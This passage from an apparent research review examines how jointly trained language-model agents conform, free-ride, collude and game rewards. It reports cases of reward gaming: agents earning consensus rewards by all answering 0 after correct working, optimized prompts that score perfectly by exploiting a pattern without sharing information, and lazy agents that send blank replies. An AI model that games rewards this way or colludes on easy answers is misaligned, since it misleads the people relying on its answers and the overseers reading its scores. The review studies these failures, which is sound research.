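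Wang and Yang then required each agent to name the medical fact behind every claim and to say whether it agreed with a specific claim by another agent. Similarity rose from about 0.84 to 0.91 during these debates. The increase may reflect better discussion, but agents that must refer to one another's claims will also repeat one another's words. Copying an explanation would produce an even higher score. Similar reasons are evidence of deliberation only if the agents can defend them, for example when someone changes the question slightly or inserts an error.

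### What training changes

All of these results concern agents that had no training in debate. The closest look at how joint training changes conformity comes from Park and colleagues, who counted how trained MAPoRL agents revised their answers. They compared agents without extra incentives with agents trained with an incentive for revising their answers well, either when the majority was right (*α*₁) or when it was wrong (*α*₀). The table shows the proportion of each kind of change:

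| Change of answer | No incentive | *α*₁ = 2 | *α*₀ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong, majority right | 0.0529 | 0.0270 | 0.0500 |
| Right to wrong, majority wrong | 0.0563 | 0.0521 | 0.0563 |
| Wrong to right, majority right | 0.2286 | 0.2194 | 0.2272 |
| Wrong to right, majority wrong | 0.1244 | 0.1259 | 0.1241 |

With *α*₁, agents abandoned correct majorities about half as often. The incentive seems to have led them to keep correct answers that others shared, rather than to follow majorities in general. General conformity would have made them give in to wrong majorities more often, but the proportion of cases in which they did so fell slightly, from 0.0563 to 0.0521. They also did not join correct majorities more often.

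This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about consensus rewards, which agents also earn by joining a wrong majority. The agents may also have relied on the verifier's scores. All three columns describe trained agents, so the table can't show whether training made them more or less conformist.

The incentive aimed directly at herding, *α*₀, had almost no effect. Park and colleagues report that it improved Δ₀, the difference they use to summarize changes under wrong majorities, by 2.57%, but this depends on an apparent error. Without an incentive, Δ₀ should be 0.1244 − 0.0563 = 0.0681, but the table gives 0.0661. With the corrected figure, the incentive slightly lowers Δ₀, from 0.0681 to 0.0678. The table's headings for Δ₀ and Δ₁, the corresponding difference for right majorities, also appear to be swapped.

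A companion table covers the *β* incentives, which concern an agent's influence on the majority. Under *β*₀, the proportion of cases in which the majority went from wrong to right after an agent's wrong answer fell from 0.0226 to 0.0161. The proportion in which it went from right to wrong after such an answer also fell, from 0.0453 to 0.0360, and the benefit came from this second drop. Park and colleagues nevertheless conclude that *β*₀ encouraged agents to give wrong answers that helped the others.

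Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, tested models against scripted peers before and after reinforcement learning. In their quiz, KAIROS, a program records the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. It then shows the model invented answers from other agents and a history of how often those agents have agreed with the model. If the model was right, a peer may repeat its answer or give the most or least plausible wrong one. Song and colleagues measure *resistance*, the share of right answers the model keeps, and *utility*, the share of wrong answers it corrects.

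The experiments covered five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and compared several training methods. Training models to imitate correct answers lowered resistance by about 16 points and raised utility by about 7. GRPO with a correctness reward kept resistance within one point of its original level and still improved utility. When Qwen-14B faced the most plausible wrong answers, GRPO raised its resistance from 54.0% to 57.7% and its utility from 13.9% to 16.7%. Models trained with the best version of GRPO answered 65.6% of questions correctly alone and 60.7% with the scripted peers.

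It is less clear whether training made the models more stable under pressure. The paper's abstract and conclusion describe a loss of robustness, measured as the relative change in accuracy when peers are present. The detailed results show that the effect depended on the model and the training. When the training examples included peers' answers, models with 3 billion parameters lost about 4% in robustness, while larger ones gained about 4%. Models trained without peers' answers became less robust, even though their accuracy on their own improved. This fits the idea that agents need practice with unreliable peers, but each model in the experiment trained with scripted peers that did not learn, and it received no reward for agreeing with them.

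No published study appears to have tested agents against a planted wrong majority both before and after joint training, whether the training rewarded correctness or agreement. Without such a test, it is hard to tell whether a rise in unanimity like the one after MACA training comes from better reasoning, more readable answers or greater conformity. A useful test would include some scripted groups that defend a wrong answer with a faulty argument and others that defend a right answer with a sound one. If training had increased herding, agents would join both kinds of group more often, whereas if it had improved deliberation, they would join the groups with sound arguments more often and the others less.

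### Learning whom to listen to

A separate program can decide which messages the agents read, so that the agents themselves need not be trained to resist a majority. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains two small networks and leaves the language models unchanged. After each round, a program measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are. One network uses these similarities to choose which other agents each agent will read in the next round, and the other uses them to set how random each agent's answers will be. Both networks receive a correctness reward for the group's final answer.

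Wu and colleagues report higher accuracy with fewer tokens on mathematics and general questions. The networks' only input is how similar the responses are, so they can't identify which response is right. They can learn, for example, when to shield a dissenting agent from a uniform majority, but the same rule would shield the agent even when it is wrong.

The method of Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, does use the content of the messages. A small network reads the question, a candidate message and a numerical profile of the agent that will receive it. It then decides whether to pass the message on, taking into account the messages it has already selected for that agent. During training, the reward for each decision depends on how the receiving agent's answer changes:

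| Agent's answer | Reward for passing the message on | Reward for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Stays right | *k* × *a* | *a* |
| Goes from right to wrong | −2*a* | – |
| Goes from wrong to right | 2*a* | – |
| Stays wrong | −*a* / (*N* − 1) | −*a* / (*N* − 1) |

Here *a* sets the size of the reward and is larger in later rounds, *N* is the number of agents in a round, and *k* lies between −1 and 1. If *k* is below 1, the network gets a higher reward for withholding messages from an agent that is already right, which protects the agent from being talked out of its answer. The reward never depends on whether the agents agree.

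Ye and colleagues tested this with three different models, Grok, GPT and Mistral, on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks:

| Method | MATH-Hard | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among three answers | 55.0% | 58.7% | 60.7% |
| Debate in which everyone reads everything | 65.7% | 67.5% | 63.7% |
| Debate with randomly withheld messages | 64.5% | 65.3% | 64.2% |
| Debate with learned selection | 68.2% | 68.7% | 66.3% |

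Learned selection scored 1.2 to 2.7 points higher than full debate, which is within the variation the researchers report between runs. They also claim it is the first debate method to beat voting on every benchmark at the same cost. On MMLU-Pro, however, a vote among more independent answers from the same three models reached 66.2%, about 0.2 points lower, and cost about a fifth less than the debate.

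## Free-riding and lazy agents

An agent must read the other answers to follow a majority, but under a team reward it can receive the score without doing any of the work. The economist Bengt Holmström analyzed this problem in 1982 as moral hazard in teams, where members share what they produce but can't observe one another's effort. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) restates Holmström's model and uses it to build a test for language models.

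### What one voter's effort is worth

In the model, each member chooses how much effort to make and bears the cost alone, while the team divides the output. Extra effort is worthwhile for the team if

gain in output > cost of the effort

but it is worthwhile for member *i*, who receives a share *αᵢ* of the output, only if

*αᵢ* × gain in output > cost of the effort

Suppose three partners split their earnings equally, and an extra hour of work costs the partner who does it 1 and earns the firm 2. The firm as a whole gains 1, but the partner gets back only 2/3, losing 1/3. If all three worked the extra hour, each would be better off by 1. Holmström's main result is that when effort is hidden and the members divide the whole output among themselves, no rule for dividing it generally leads everyone to make the efficient effort. The team needs an additional mechanism, such as monitoring, penalties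 or an outside owner who keeps part of the output.

Unlike a firm dividing its earnings, a training program can give every agent the full score. The share *α* is then 1, so sharing no longer dilutes the incentive. An agent may still gain nothing from its effort, because one agent's effort often doesn't change the group's answer.

Take the three independent voters from the earlier example, each right 60% of the time on questions with two options. If one of them stops working and guesses, its own accuracy drops to 50%. This affects the majority only when the other two disagree, which happens with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The value of the voter's effort to the group is therefore 0.48 × 0.1 = 0.048. With eleven voters, the other ten must split five to five, which has a probability of 252 × 0.24⁵ = 0.20:

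| Voters | Group accuracy if all work | Group accuracy if one guesses | Value of one voter's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64.8% | 60.0% | 0.048 |
| 11 | 75.3% | 73.3% | 0.020 |

Suppose working lowers each voter's reward by 0.03, for example through a penalty on long answers. In the group of three, working still earns more than guessing. In the group of eleven, guessing earns more whatever the other ten do, because the gain from one voter's effort never exceeds 0.025. If all eleven guess, the group's accuracy falls from 75.3% to 50%, and each voter's reward is 0.50, compared with 0.72 if all had worked.

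Whether that is a failure depends on what the penalty represents. If 0.03 accurately reflects the computation each voter uses, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1, then having all eleven voters work adds 0.33 in penalties for a gain of 0.25, so a smaller group would be better. If the penalty is only there to keep the answers tidy, the group has lost accuracy without any benefit.

Without any penalty, working always raises a voter's expected reward slightly, but a shared score is so noisy that training may have trouble detecting the difference. For the gap in group score between working and guessing to be twice its standard error, an optimizer would need about 800 runs of each kind in the group of three and about 3,800 in the group of eleven. It would need about 200 if it scored the voter's own answer.

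### A reasoner that left the reasoning to the planner

*Lazy agents* have appeared in ReMA, a system introduced in 2025 with only two agents. A planner and a reasoner take turns on a mathematics problem. The planner is supposed to break the problem down and check progress, and the reasoner to carry out the steps. Both are the same model with different instructions. Training uses GRPO with one reward for the final answer, and every turn of both agents gets the same advantage.

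Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that after this training the reasoner often sent blank messages or repeated what the planner had written. In one problem, the agents had to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner did the whole calculation itself, accounting for the two Ls but overlooking the second E, and got 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoner sent a blank reply, the planner ended the discussion, and the reasoner gave 2,520 as the final answer. In a system the researchers trained differently, the planner asked which letters repeat, and the reasoner found both pairs and correctly calculated 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260.

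To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues block the model's attention to one message and compare the probabilities it assigns to the next message's tokens with and without the block. If the probabilities hardly differ, the blocked message had little influence. Before training, the planner and the reasoner both had substantial influence. During ReMA training, the planner's influence grew, while the reasoner's rose slightly and then fell almost to zero.

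A message can have a lot of influence without being useful, as when the planner adopts a confident mistake. Correctly confirming the planner's result is useful but has little influence. The measure still works well for detecting copies, because blocking a message that repeats earlier text removes no new information.

The loss of accuracy is less clear than the change in influence. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the untrained pair scored 75.0% and the ReMA-trained pair 74.4%, a difference of three problems. Telling the trained reasoner never to give empty or trivial replies raised the score to 75.6% and restored part of its influence. The lack of improvement from training is more telling than the small drop, since reinforcement learning usually helps a single model.

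### Dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a detail of the training formula. Multi-turn GRPO divides each run's update by the number of turns, *T*, so that long discussions do not count for more than short ones. Each turn therefore has a weight of 1/2 in a two-turn run and 1/4 in a four-turn run.

Their theorem compares two runs that begin identically and earn the same reward, one with *T*short turns and one with *T*long. The update from a given turn is larger in the short run unless the long run's update, before division by the number of turns, is at least *T*long/*T*short times as large. If both runs end with the right answer, training strengthens the choice that led to the short run more than the choice that led to the long one. Lazy runs are short because an agent that sends blank messages doesn't keep a discussion going. In the first 20 training steps,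 runs with empty or copied messages consistently had fewer turns than the others.

The argument has a gap. Zhang and colleagues write that when both runs are wrong, training penalizes the short one less. Their formula implies the opposite, because dividing by a smaller number makes a penalty larger too. Consider four runs on the same question:

| Run | Advantage | Weight per turn | Update per turn |
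|---|---|---|---|
| Two turns, right | +1 | 1/2 | +1/2 |
| Two turns, wrong | −1 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Four turns, right | +1 | 1/4 | +1/4 |
| Four turns, wrong | −1 | 1/4 | −1/4 |

If short and long discussions are equally accurate, dividing by the number of turns favors neither on average, because the updates for the short discussions cancel out and so do those for the long ones. The division does favor discussions that are short when they succeed and long when they fail. A planner that solves easy problems by itself and stops would fit that pattern, but the theorem doesn't show that this happened.

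### Repairing the incentives

Dr. MAMR ("Multi-Agent Meta-Reasoning Done Right") makes three changes to ReMA. First, it stops dividing by the number of turns.

The second is a reward for influence. For each message, the program compares how probable the next message is with and without that message in the history. A single comparison depends heavily on the exact wording, and sampling many continuations would be expensive. The program therefore collects messages with nearly the same meaning from all runs and averages their influence. (As printed, the formula subtracts the two log-probabilities in the order that would reward the least influential messages, which is presumably a slip.)

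The third change lets the reasoner start over. Longer discussions give it more chances to become attached to an early mistake, so it can write a special marker that discards its own previous messages while keeping the planner's instructions. The reward for a restart is +1 if hiding the discarded messages makes a correct final answer more probable or a wrong one less probable, and −1 in the opposite cases. Each message's advantage is then

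outcome + 0.1 × influence + 0.1 × restart

with each term put on a common scale first. The outcome still dominates, so a message can't earn much merely by being influential.

Zhang and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5. These are the average accuracies on seven sets of mathematics problems:

| Model size | One agent, trained | Two agents, untrained | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
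| 3 billion | 45.7% | 30.6% | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.1% | 50.2% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 58.1% | 55.4% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

ReMA did worse than a single trained agent at every model size, and Dr. MAMR did better. With the 7-billion-parameter model, nearly half of Dr. MAMR's 3.3-point lead over the single agent comes from two tests with only 30 and 40 problems. Both agents' influence rose during Dr. MAMR's training, which was also more stable than ReMA's. ReMA's reward on the training problems dropped to zero after about 150 steps with the 7-billion-parameter model, and its training collapsed after 20 steps with the smallest model on an easier set of problems.

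Some of the improvement may come from another difference in training. A model rarely restarts its reasoning unprompted, so the researchers first taught it to do so with worked examples to which GPT-4o had added faulty steps followed by a restart.

### Is the shared reward to blame?

The researchers also removed one change at a time from the 7-billion-parameter version. Averaged over the four tests they used for this comparison, the results were:

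| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dr. MAMR | 50.0% |
| Without restarts | 47.2% |
| With division by the number of turns | 45.0% |
| Without the influence reward | 43.6% |
| One agent, trained | 46.2% |
| ReMA | 41.0% |

Both the division by the number of turns and the lack of individual credit seem to matter. The system without the influence reward, which no longer uses this division, gained less than three points over ReMA and remained below the single agent. Restoring the division while keeping the other two changes lowered the score by five points. But the tests are small, and no reported version of ReMA removes only the division.

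Free-riding in Holmström's sense is a poor explanation for ReMA's lazy reasoner. ReMA doesn't penalize effort, so the reasoner gains nothing by staying silent. The reasoner and planner also share weights, so they can't have conflicting interests. The shared reward for the final answer is the same whichever agent does the work. Once the planner had begun to calculate everything itself, the reasoner could add little by repeating the calculation, and the reward gave no incentive to shift the work back to the reasoner.

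Laziness cannot be ReMA's only problem. If one agent had simply stopped contributing during training, the pair should have done about as well as one agent trained alone, but it scored three points lower. The unstable training may account for part of the difference.

Zhang and colleagues also tried having a separate model grade each turn, but training collapsed within 30 steps. They blame reward hacking, or earning a high score in ways the designers did not intend. But in their formula, the grade changes not the reward but the ratio that limits the size of each update, so the collapse is weak evidence against grading individual turns.

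### Paying to help a partner

In ReMA, an agent saves nothing by being idle. In Malenfant's Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, by contrast, an agent gives up a definite amount of reward to help its partner. Each of the two agents must choose an option for its own case. The options have visible values, but one of them is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. In the first stage, an agent either answers a simple question of its own or accepts this loss to look up the unsafe option in its partner's case. It can then post a warning before both agents choose.

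An agent earns 0.35 for answering its own question, 0.15 for choosing the best safe option and another 0.50 if both agents choose correctly. A query costs 0.10, and an agent that makes one gives up the 0.35. If the agents pass on what they find, follow the warnings they receive and choose wrongly without one, the payoffs to the first agent are:

| First agent | Partner queries | Partner answers its own question |
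|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Answers its own question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Both agents do best if both query. But an agent that queries alone loses 0.10, while its partner gets the warning without querying and earns 0.50. Querying is the better choice only if the partner queries with probability above 0.9. Neither agent gains by switching on its own when both query or when neither does, so they can get stuck in the worse outcome, where neither queries.

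Raising the query penalty to between 0.15 and 0.30 worsens the conflict and produces the free-rider problem Holmström described. Both agents still get more reward if both query than if neither does, but each would get even more by leaving the query to the other.

In the game, an agent's effort is worth nothing unless all the others make it too, whereas in a vote it is worth about the same whether the others work or guess (0.048 or 0.050 with three voters). Adding agents makes effort in the game harder to justify. With three agents, each would have to expect each of the others to query with a probability of about 0.95 for its own query to be worthwhile.

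### The boundary *α** = 0.35 + *k*

In a second experiment, Malenfant removed the uncertainty about the partner. A scripted partner always queried, and the team succeeded exactly when the tested model queried too. The experiment varied the price of a query, *k*, and the model's share of the team reward, *α*. The two agents' team rewards add up to 1, so the model earns *α* − *k* by querying and 0.35 by answering its own question. (The 0.15 for its own choice is the same in both cases.) Querying therefore pays when *α* is above

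*α** = 0.35 + *k*

At a price of 0.10, for example, a model that maximizes its own payoff should query if its share is above 0.45. Below that share, querying still increases the two agents' total payoff.

Five models each made 3,015 decisions. Three of them switched close to the predicted boundary, with average errors of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows how often they queried when doing so would have lost them 0.05, made no difference or gained them 0.05:

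| Model | Loses 0.05 | No difference | Gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

The other two models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5, queried more than half the time at every price and share, so they had no boundary to measure. Fable queried in 97.9% of the decisions where querying lowered its own payoff. Opus queried in 46.3% of such decisions, although rarely just below the boundary. Both models understood the payoffs. When asked separately which choice had the higher payoff, all five models were right at least 99.7% of the time. In some explanations, Fable and Opus acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the partner from an unsafe choice.

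A model that correctly calculates its own payoff and acts on it will help less when helping doesn't raise that payoff, so greater capability alone doesn't remove free-riding. But the same models can behave differently when both agents are free to choose. In the full game with two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, agents queried 98.9% of the time at a price of 0.15 and 70.0% at 0.30, though at most prices in that range either agent would have earned more by letting the other query. Fable, which readily helped a scripted partner, queried only 5.6% of the time at 0.15.

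These models had not been trained on the game's rewards, so the results describe how they respond to incentives written in a prompt. They don't show how joint training with such incentives would change the models' weights.

### Perfect scores without the work

Malenfant also tested optimizing the prompts instead, using GEPA, which has a model read its own transcripts and scores and propose better instructions without changing its weights. For Muse, this raised the rate at which both agents chose correctly from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of opportunities in which agents paid for a query fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

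The agents had found a way to choose without the information, because the unsafe option in this version of the game always had the highest visible value. This pattern can be learned from the scores of many games but not from any single game. All three optimized prompts told the agents to avoid the option with the highest value and take the next-highest.

To confirm this, Malenfant kept the prompts fixed and changed where the unsafe option was:

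| Position of the unsafe option | Muse, original prompt | Muse, optimized prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Always the highest value | 22.2% | 100% |
| Unrelated to value | 89.1% | 12.5% |
| Always the lowest value | 100% | 0% |

Muse's optimized prompts hurt performance once the pattern changed. Claude Opus 4.8 also reached 100% on the original game with each of three optimized prompts. One told the agents to query every time and kept working after the change. The other two relied on the pattern and failed as Muse's had. The team's score on the original game therefore could not show which prompts relied on the pattern.

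In the original game, the shortcut is a sensible response to the reward, since spending resources on something the agents can already predict is wasteful. Neither agent is free-riding on the other, because neither does the work. But a perfect team score looks like evidence that the agents are sharing information, even though they have stopped.

Malenfant proposes an optimization method called CREDIT to prevent this. It creates sets of games that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on visible values can solve them all. It then replays each game with and without the query. In the final stage, a prompt gets extra credit for a query only if the query raises the reward in every version of the game, after deductions for making the query.

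With CREDIT, Muse and Opus always queried and succeeded, wherever the unsafe option was. Smaller models improved but still failed to use much of what they learned. OLMo-7B, for example, queried 99.0% of the time in the original game, but its team succeeded in only 42.2% of games. The team's success rate was 2.9% after ordinary prompt optimization.

The method can also lead to unnecessary queries. The optimizer taught Opus to query, but not to recognize when a query was worthwhile. When the unsafe option always has the lowest value, choosing the highest-value option is right without any query. Opus still queried every time in these cases and took the penalty, although no query led to a better result than the best alternative.

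### What would have happened without the agent

Dr. MAMR and CREDIT both estimate what a message contributed. The most direct way is to compare the group's actual result with a *counterfactual* result, which the group would have reached without the message or with a different message.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, remove a whole agent. Their system has a "thinker", which writes down some reasoning, and a "solver", which reads it and gives the final answer. In their method, CCPO, the solver also answers each question without the thinker's help. The thinker's credit is

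credit = reward with the thinker − reward without the thinker

The thinker's contribution is 1 if the solver succeeds only with its help, 0 if the help makes no difference and −1 if the solver is right alone but wrong with help. The solver's contribution can't be measured by removing it, since no one would give the answer, so its reward combines its results with and without help. The result with help gets more weight if the thinker has been useful in the past.

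Under a shared reward, a thinker that contributes nothing still scores 1 whenever the solver is right. CCPO gives it 0, but Li and colleagues prove that this, like the subtraction in MADA-RL, changes only the noise in the thinker's updates and not their average direction, so the average incentive to free-ride is the same as under the shared reward. They also show that the noise can fall, but they compare it only with the noise when nothing is subtracted.

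GRPO already subtracts the group's average reward, so also subtracting the solver's reward without the thinker, as CCPO does, may add noise. Suppose the solver is right in all four runs with the thinker's help, and in two of four separate runs without it. Under a shared reward, all four of the thinker's messages earn the same reward, so each gets an advantage of zero. Under CCPO, the credits are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so training reinforces two of the messages and discourages the other two, only because of luck in runs where the solver never saw them.

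The results are positive but modest. On MATH500, with GRPO, the accuracies were:

| Model | Untrained | Shared reward | CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.0% | 60.0% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.2% | 51.8% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.4% | 75.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.4% | 78.0% | 79.4% |

CCPO's gains over the shared reward are 5 to 11 problems out of 500, based on single training runs. On the other tests, CCPO was better in nine comparisons and worse in five. With a different optimizer, OLMo-3-7B reached 87.0% on MATH500 with the shared reward and 84.4% with CCPO.

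This experiment also bears on the cause of laziness in ReMA. Every run here has two messages, so dividing by the number of turns treats all runs alike. The shared reward improved all four models on MATH500, and individual credit added only one or two more points. However, the researchers did not measure the thinker's contribution after training with the shared reward. After training with CCPO, removing the thinker lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the thinker helped, but most of the accuracy came from the solver.

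Li and colleagues also tested SEPO, a method that needs less compute, in which the two agents grade themselves and each other. Each agent's reward starts at +1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one, and the grades adjust it slightly. An unusually high grade increases an agent's reward when the answer is right and its penalty when the answer is wrong. On MATH500, SEPO was never more than 1.4 points better than the shared reward. It also depends on the agents grading honestly, which the reward does nothing to ensure.

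### Replaying the discussion from one message

Removing an agent shows how much it contributes overall, but not which of its messages are better than others. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead replace one message and rerun the rest of the discussion. This is unusually easy with language models because, if everything the agents read is in a written record, a program can restore any point in the discussion exactly, whereas a robot can't return to an earlier moment in the physical world.

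The C3 method stops the discussion just before a message, samples several alternatives to it from the same agent and continues the discussion from each one. An alternative's advantage is its average reward minus the average reward of the others.

In their main experiment, a "reasoner" writes a plan and an "actor" writes the solution. For each problem, the program samples two plans and four solutions to each. Suppose that three of the four solutions based on plan A are right, but only one of those based on plan B:

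| Message | Calculation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 3/4 − 1/4 | +0.50 |
| Plan B | 1/4 − 3/4 | −0.50 |
| Right solution to plan A | 1 − 2/3 | +0.33 |
| Wrong solution to plan A | 0 − 1 | −1.00 |
| Right solution to plan B | 1 − 0 | +1.00 |
| Wrong solution to plan B | 0 − 1/3 | −0.33 |

The actor that succeeded despite plan B gets the most credit, and plan B gets none. A shared reward would give both messages in that run the same positive advantage, so training would reinforce a bad plan.

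Chen and colleagues checked these estimates against a more compute-intensive reference that continued the discussion 16 times from each alternative. With four continuations, C3's ranking of the alternatives had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference. Two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so there was little room for improvement. A separate network trained on the same data to predict the rewards had a correlation of only 0.29 with the reference.

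The researchers then trained pairs of Qwen3-4B agents with C3, with MAGRPO, which uses a shared advantage, and with MAPPO, a multi-agent form of PPO that relies on a prediction network. With a limit of 512 tokens per message, C3 consistently scored higher on MATH500, averaging 82.8% compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO and 69.3% for MAPPO over five training runs each.

It shrinks when the agents can write up to 2,048 tokens. At that limit, the untrained pair already scored 88.5%, and C3 raised this to 89.5%, compared with 88.9% for MAPPO. MAGRPO reached 89.0% before its training broke down and its score fell to 1.9%. As with MACA, much of the gain under the tight limit may come from learning to finish within it. C3 also needed 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO, because it reuses each plan for four solutions instead of writing a new one every time.

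Precise credit is of little use if a message hardly affects the outcome. The researchers split the continuations for each first message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order:

| Workflow | Agreement between the halves |
|---|---|
| Two agents, one turn each | 0.64 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 0.46 |
| Three agents in a chain | 0.16 |
| Five agents in a chain | 0.15 |
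| Ten agents in a chain | 0.01 |

The decline occurs mainly because the first message affects the result less in longer chains. In the chain of ten, the first agent only restates the problem, and the true differences between its alternatives were typically about five times smaller than in the pair. The voter in a group of eleven also has less effect on the result, and when an agent has almost no effect, there is little for any method to reward.

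This also limits how much counterfactual credit can help an agent that is already lazy. If all the sampled alternatives are blank, they lead to about the same result and get advantages near zero, so training barely changes the agent. This credit has to be in place while the agent still sometimes does useful work. Dr. MAMR's influence reward has the same limitation, though it can give extra credit to even a rare useful message.

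Among the 84 entries in Zhang's survey, only C3 explicitly estimates the counterfactual value of individual messages. The systems in these training experiments also all divide the work between roles. In a debate among equals, by contrast, every agent can solve the whole problem, so removing one often does not change the outcome, even if that agent was not free-riding.

Counterfactual credit also takes the reward as given, so when the reward is for correctness, a message earns credit by making a right answer more likely. With a consensus reward, the message that did the most to make the others agree would get the most credit, and a sound objection would get a negative advantage if it kept the group from agreeing.

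## Collusion on an easy answer

In the simplest form of tacit collusion, agents can earn a consensus reward without exchanging messages by all giving the same easy answer, such as A or 0, to every question.

Agents that collude tacitly by always answering 0 have nothing to tell one another, so they don't need to hide messages in ordinary-looking text, as agents do in secret communication. They also need no enforcement, because an agent under a consensus reward loses reward as soon as it departs from the common answer. A price-fixing cartel, by contrast, needs a way to punish members that undercut the others for a quick profit. Tacit collusion harms whoever relies on the group's answer.

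### Why telling the truth alone doesn't help

In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which no player can do better by changing only its own behavior. In the earlier example, three agents choose between two options that are each correct half the time, and each agent is rewarded for matching the majority. If all three always answer A, each earns 1. If one of them starts answering truthfully, it will answer B about half the time and be outvoted whenever it does, so its average reward falls to 0.5, even if it is always right.

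Honest voting is also an equilibrium, but a fragile one, and it is most fragile on hard questions. If the other two agents work independently and are right 60% of the time, the third earns 0.76 on average by giving its own answer and 0.74 by always answering A. When its own work points to B, another honest agent also answers B with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the other agents ignore the question and answer A 4% of the time, the probability that each answers B drops to 0.96 × 0.52 = 0.499, and A becomes the better choice regardless of the third agent's own work. For agents that are right 90% of the time, the probability starts at 0.82, and the others would have to answer A by default about 39% of the time before A became the better choice.

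Rewarding the group's correctness doesn't remove the constant-answer equilibrium, because a lone truthful agent can't change the majority and so neither gains nor loses by answering truthfully. Rewarding each agent's own correctness removes it, since answering truthfully raises the agent's reward from 0.5 to 0.6. Peer prediction, a family of payment rules that need no gold label, is another attempt to make constant answers unprofitable.

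An equilibrium can exist without training leading to it. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever happened to score well, without any agent working out what the others will do. But once every answer matches, all the scores are equal and GRPO's advantages are zero, so the reward doesn't move the model away.

### How the favorite answer takes over

In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) offer a proof that training with majority-vote rewards drives the probability of the answer a model is initially most likely to give to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. Under these rewards, the model samples several responses to a question, and those with the most frequent answer earn 1 while the rest earn 0.

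The proof follows a single update with learning rate *η*. To a first approximation, the logarithm of the probability of *y*\* changes by

*η* × probability of *y*\* × reward for *y*\* × (length of its gradient)² + a sum over the other answers

The gradient is the direction to move the weights to make *y*\* more likely. The reward for *y*\* is 1, so the first term can't be negative. The other answers earn 0, so their sum is 0. The probability of *y*\* therefore rises with every update, and because it can't exceed 1, Zhang, Yao and colleagues conclude that it converges to 1.

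This argument has two gaps. It assumes that the model's most likely answer always wins the vote, but another answer can win in a small sample. It also assumes that a quantity that keeps rising must reach its upper bound, but it could level off below that, for example at 0.7.

In a simple case, the conclusion still holds on average. Suppose a model gives its favorite of two answers with probability 0.6, and the program samples three responses. The favorite wins two to one in 43.2% of samples and loses two to one in 28.8%. The remaining samples are unanimous and cause no update, so training strengthens the favorite more often than it weakens it. For a favorite with probability *p*, the average push toward it is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), which stays positive until *p* reaches 1. Early in training, when *p* is close to one half, chance can still make the other answer the favorite.

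The proposition covers one question at a time. A model that becomes certain of a different answer to each question isn't colluding, and if those answers are right, it has learned what it should. A model will give the same answer to every question only if a tendency learned on one question spreads to the others, which can happen because the model uses the same weights for all of them.

### Correct working, then zero

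Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters, on 1,024 science questions, each of which it had solved at least once in 16 attempts before training. For each question, they used the most frequent of 16 answers as the label and updated the model on eight of the responses. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

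Rahman and colleagues show two responses from step 846. The first is to a question about how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration. The model correctly calculated 0.2 moles × 342 grams per mole = 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. The second is to a question about the top speed of a wheel driven by a constant torque *τ*₀ against friction proportional to its speed, with constant *k*. The model correctly derived *τ*₀/*k* but again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because, according to the paper, all the sampled responses gave the same answer.

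The model could still solve these problems, but its final answer no longer depended on the solution. The reward compared only final answers, so a response could work through a problem correctly and still end in 0 without losing any reward. The agreement score would have been perfect, but the problem would have been obvious to anyone who read a single response.

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2025) shows the same behavior in mathematics. One problem is to find the sum of the numerator and denominator of 3 + 1/(3 + 1/(3 + 1/3)) in lowest terms. A model trained with a majority-vote reward correctly found 109/33 and added 109 + 33 = 142, but gave the value as 0 in the next sentence.

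### Rising agreement, falling accuracy

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had already followed such a collapse through a long training run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using the most frequent of 32 answers as the label, much as Zuo and colleagues did in TTRL, and tested it on AIME and AMC problems outside the training data. With each of three training sets, the model's accuracy peaked at about twice its level before training.

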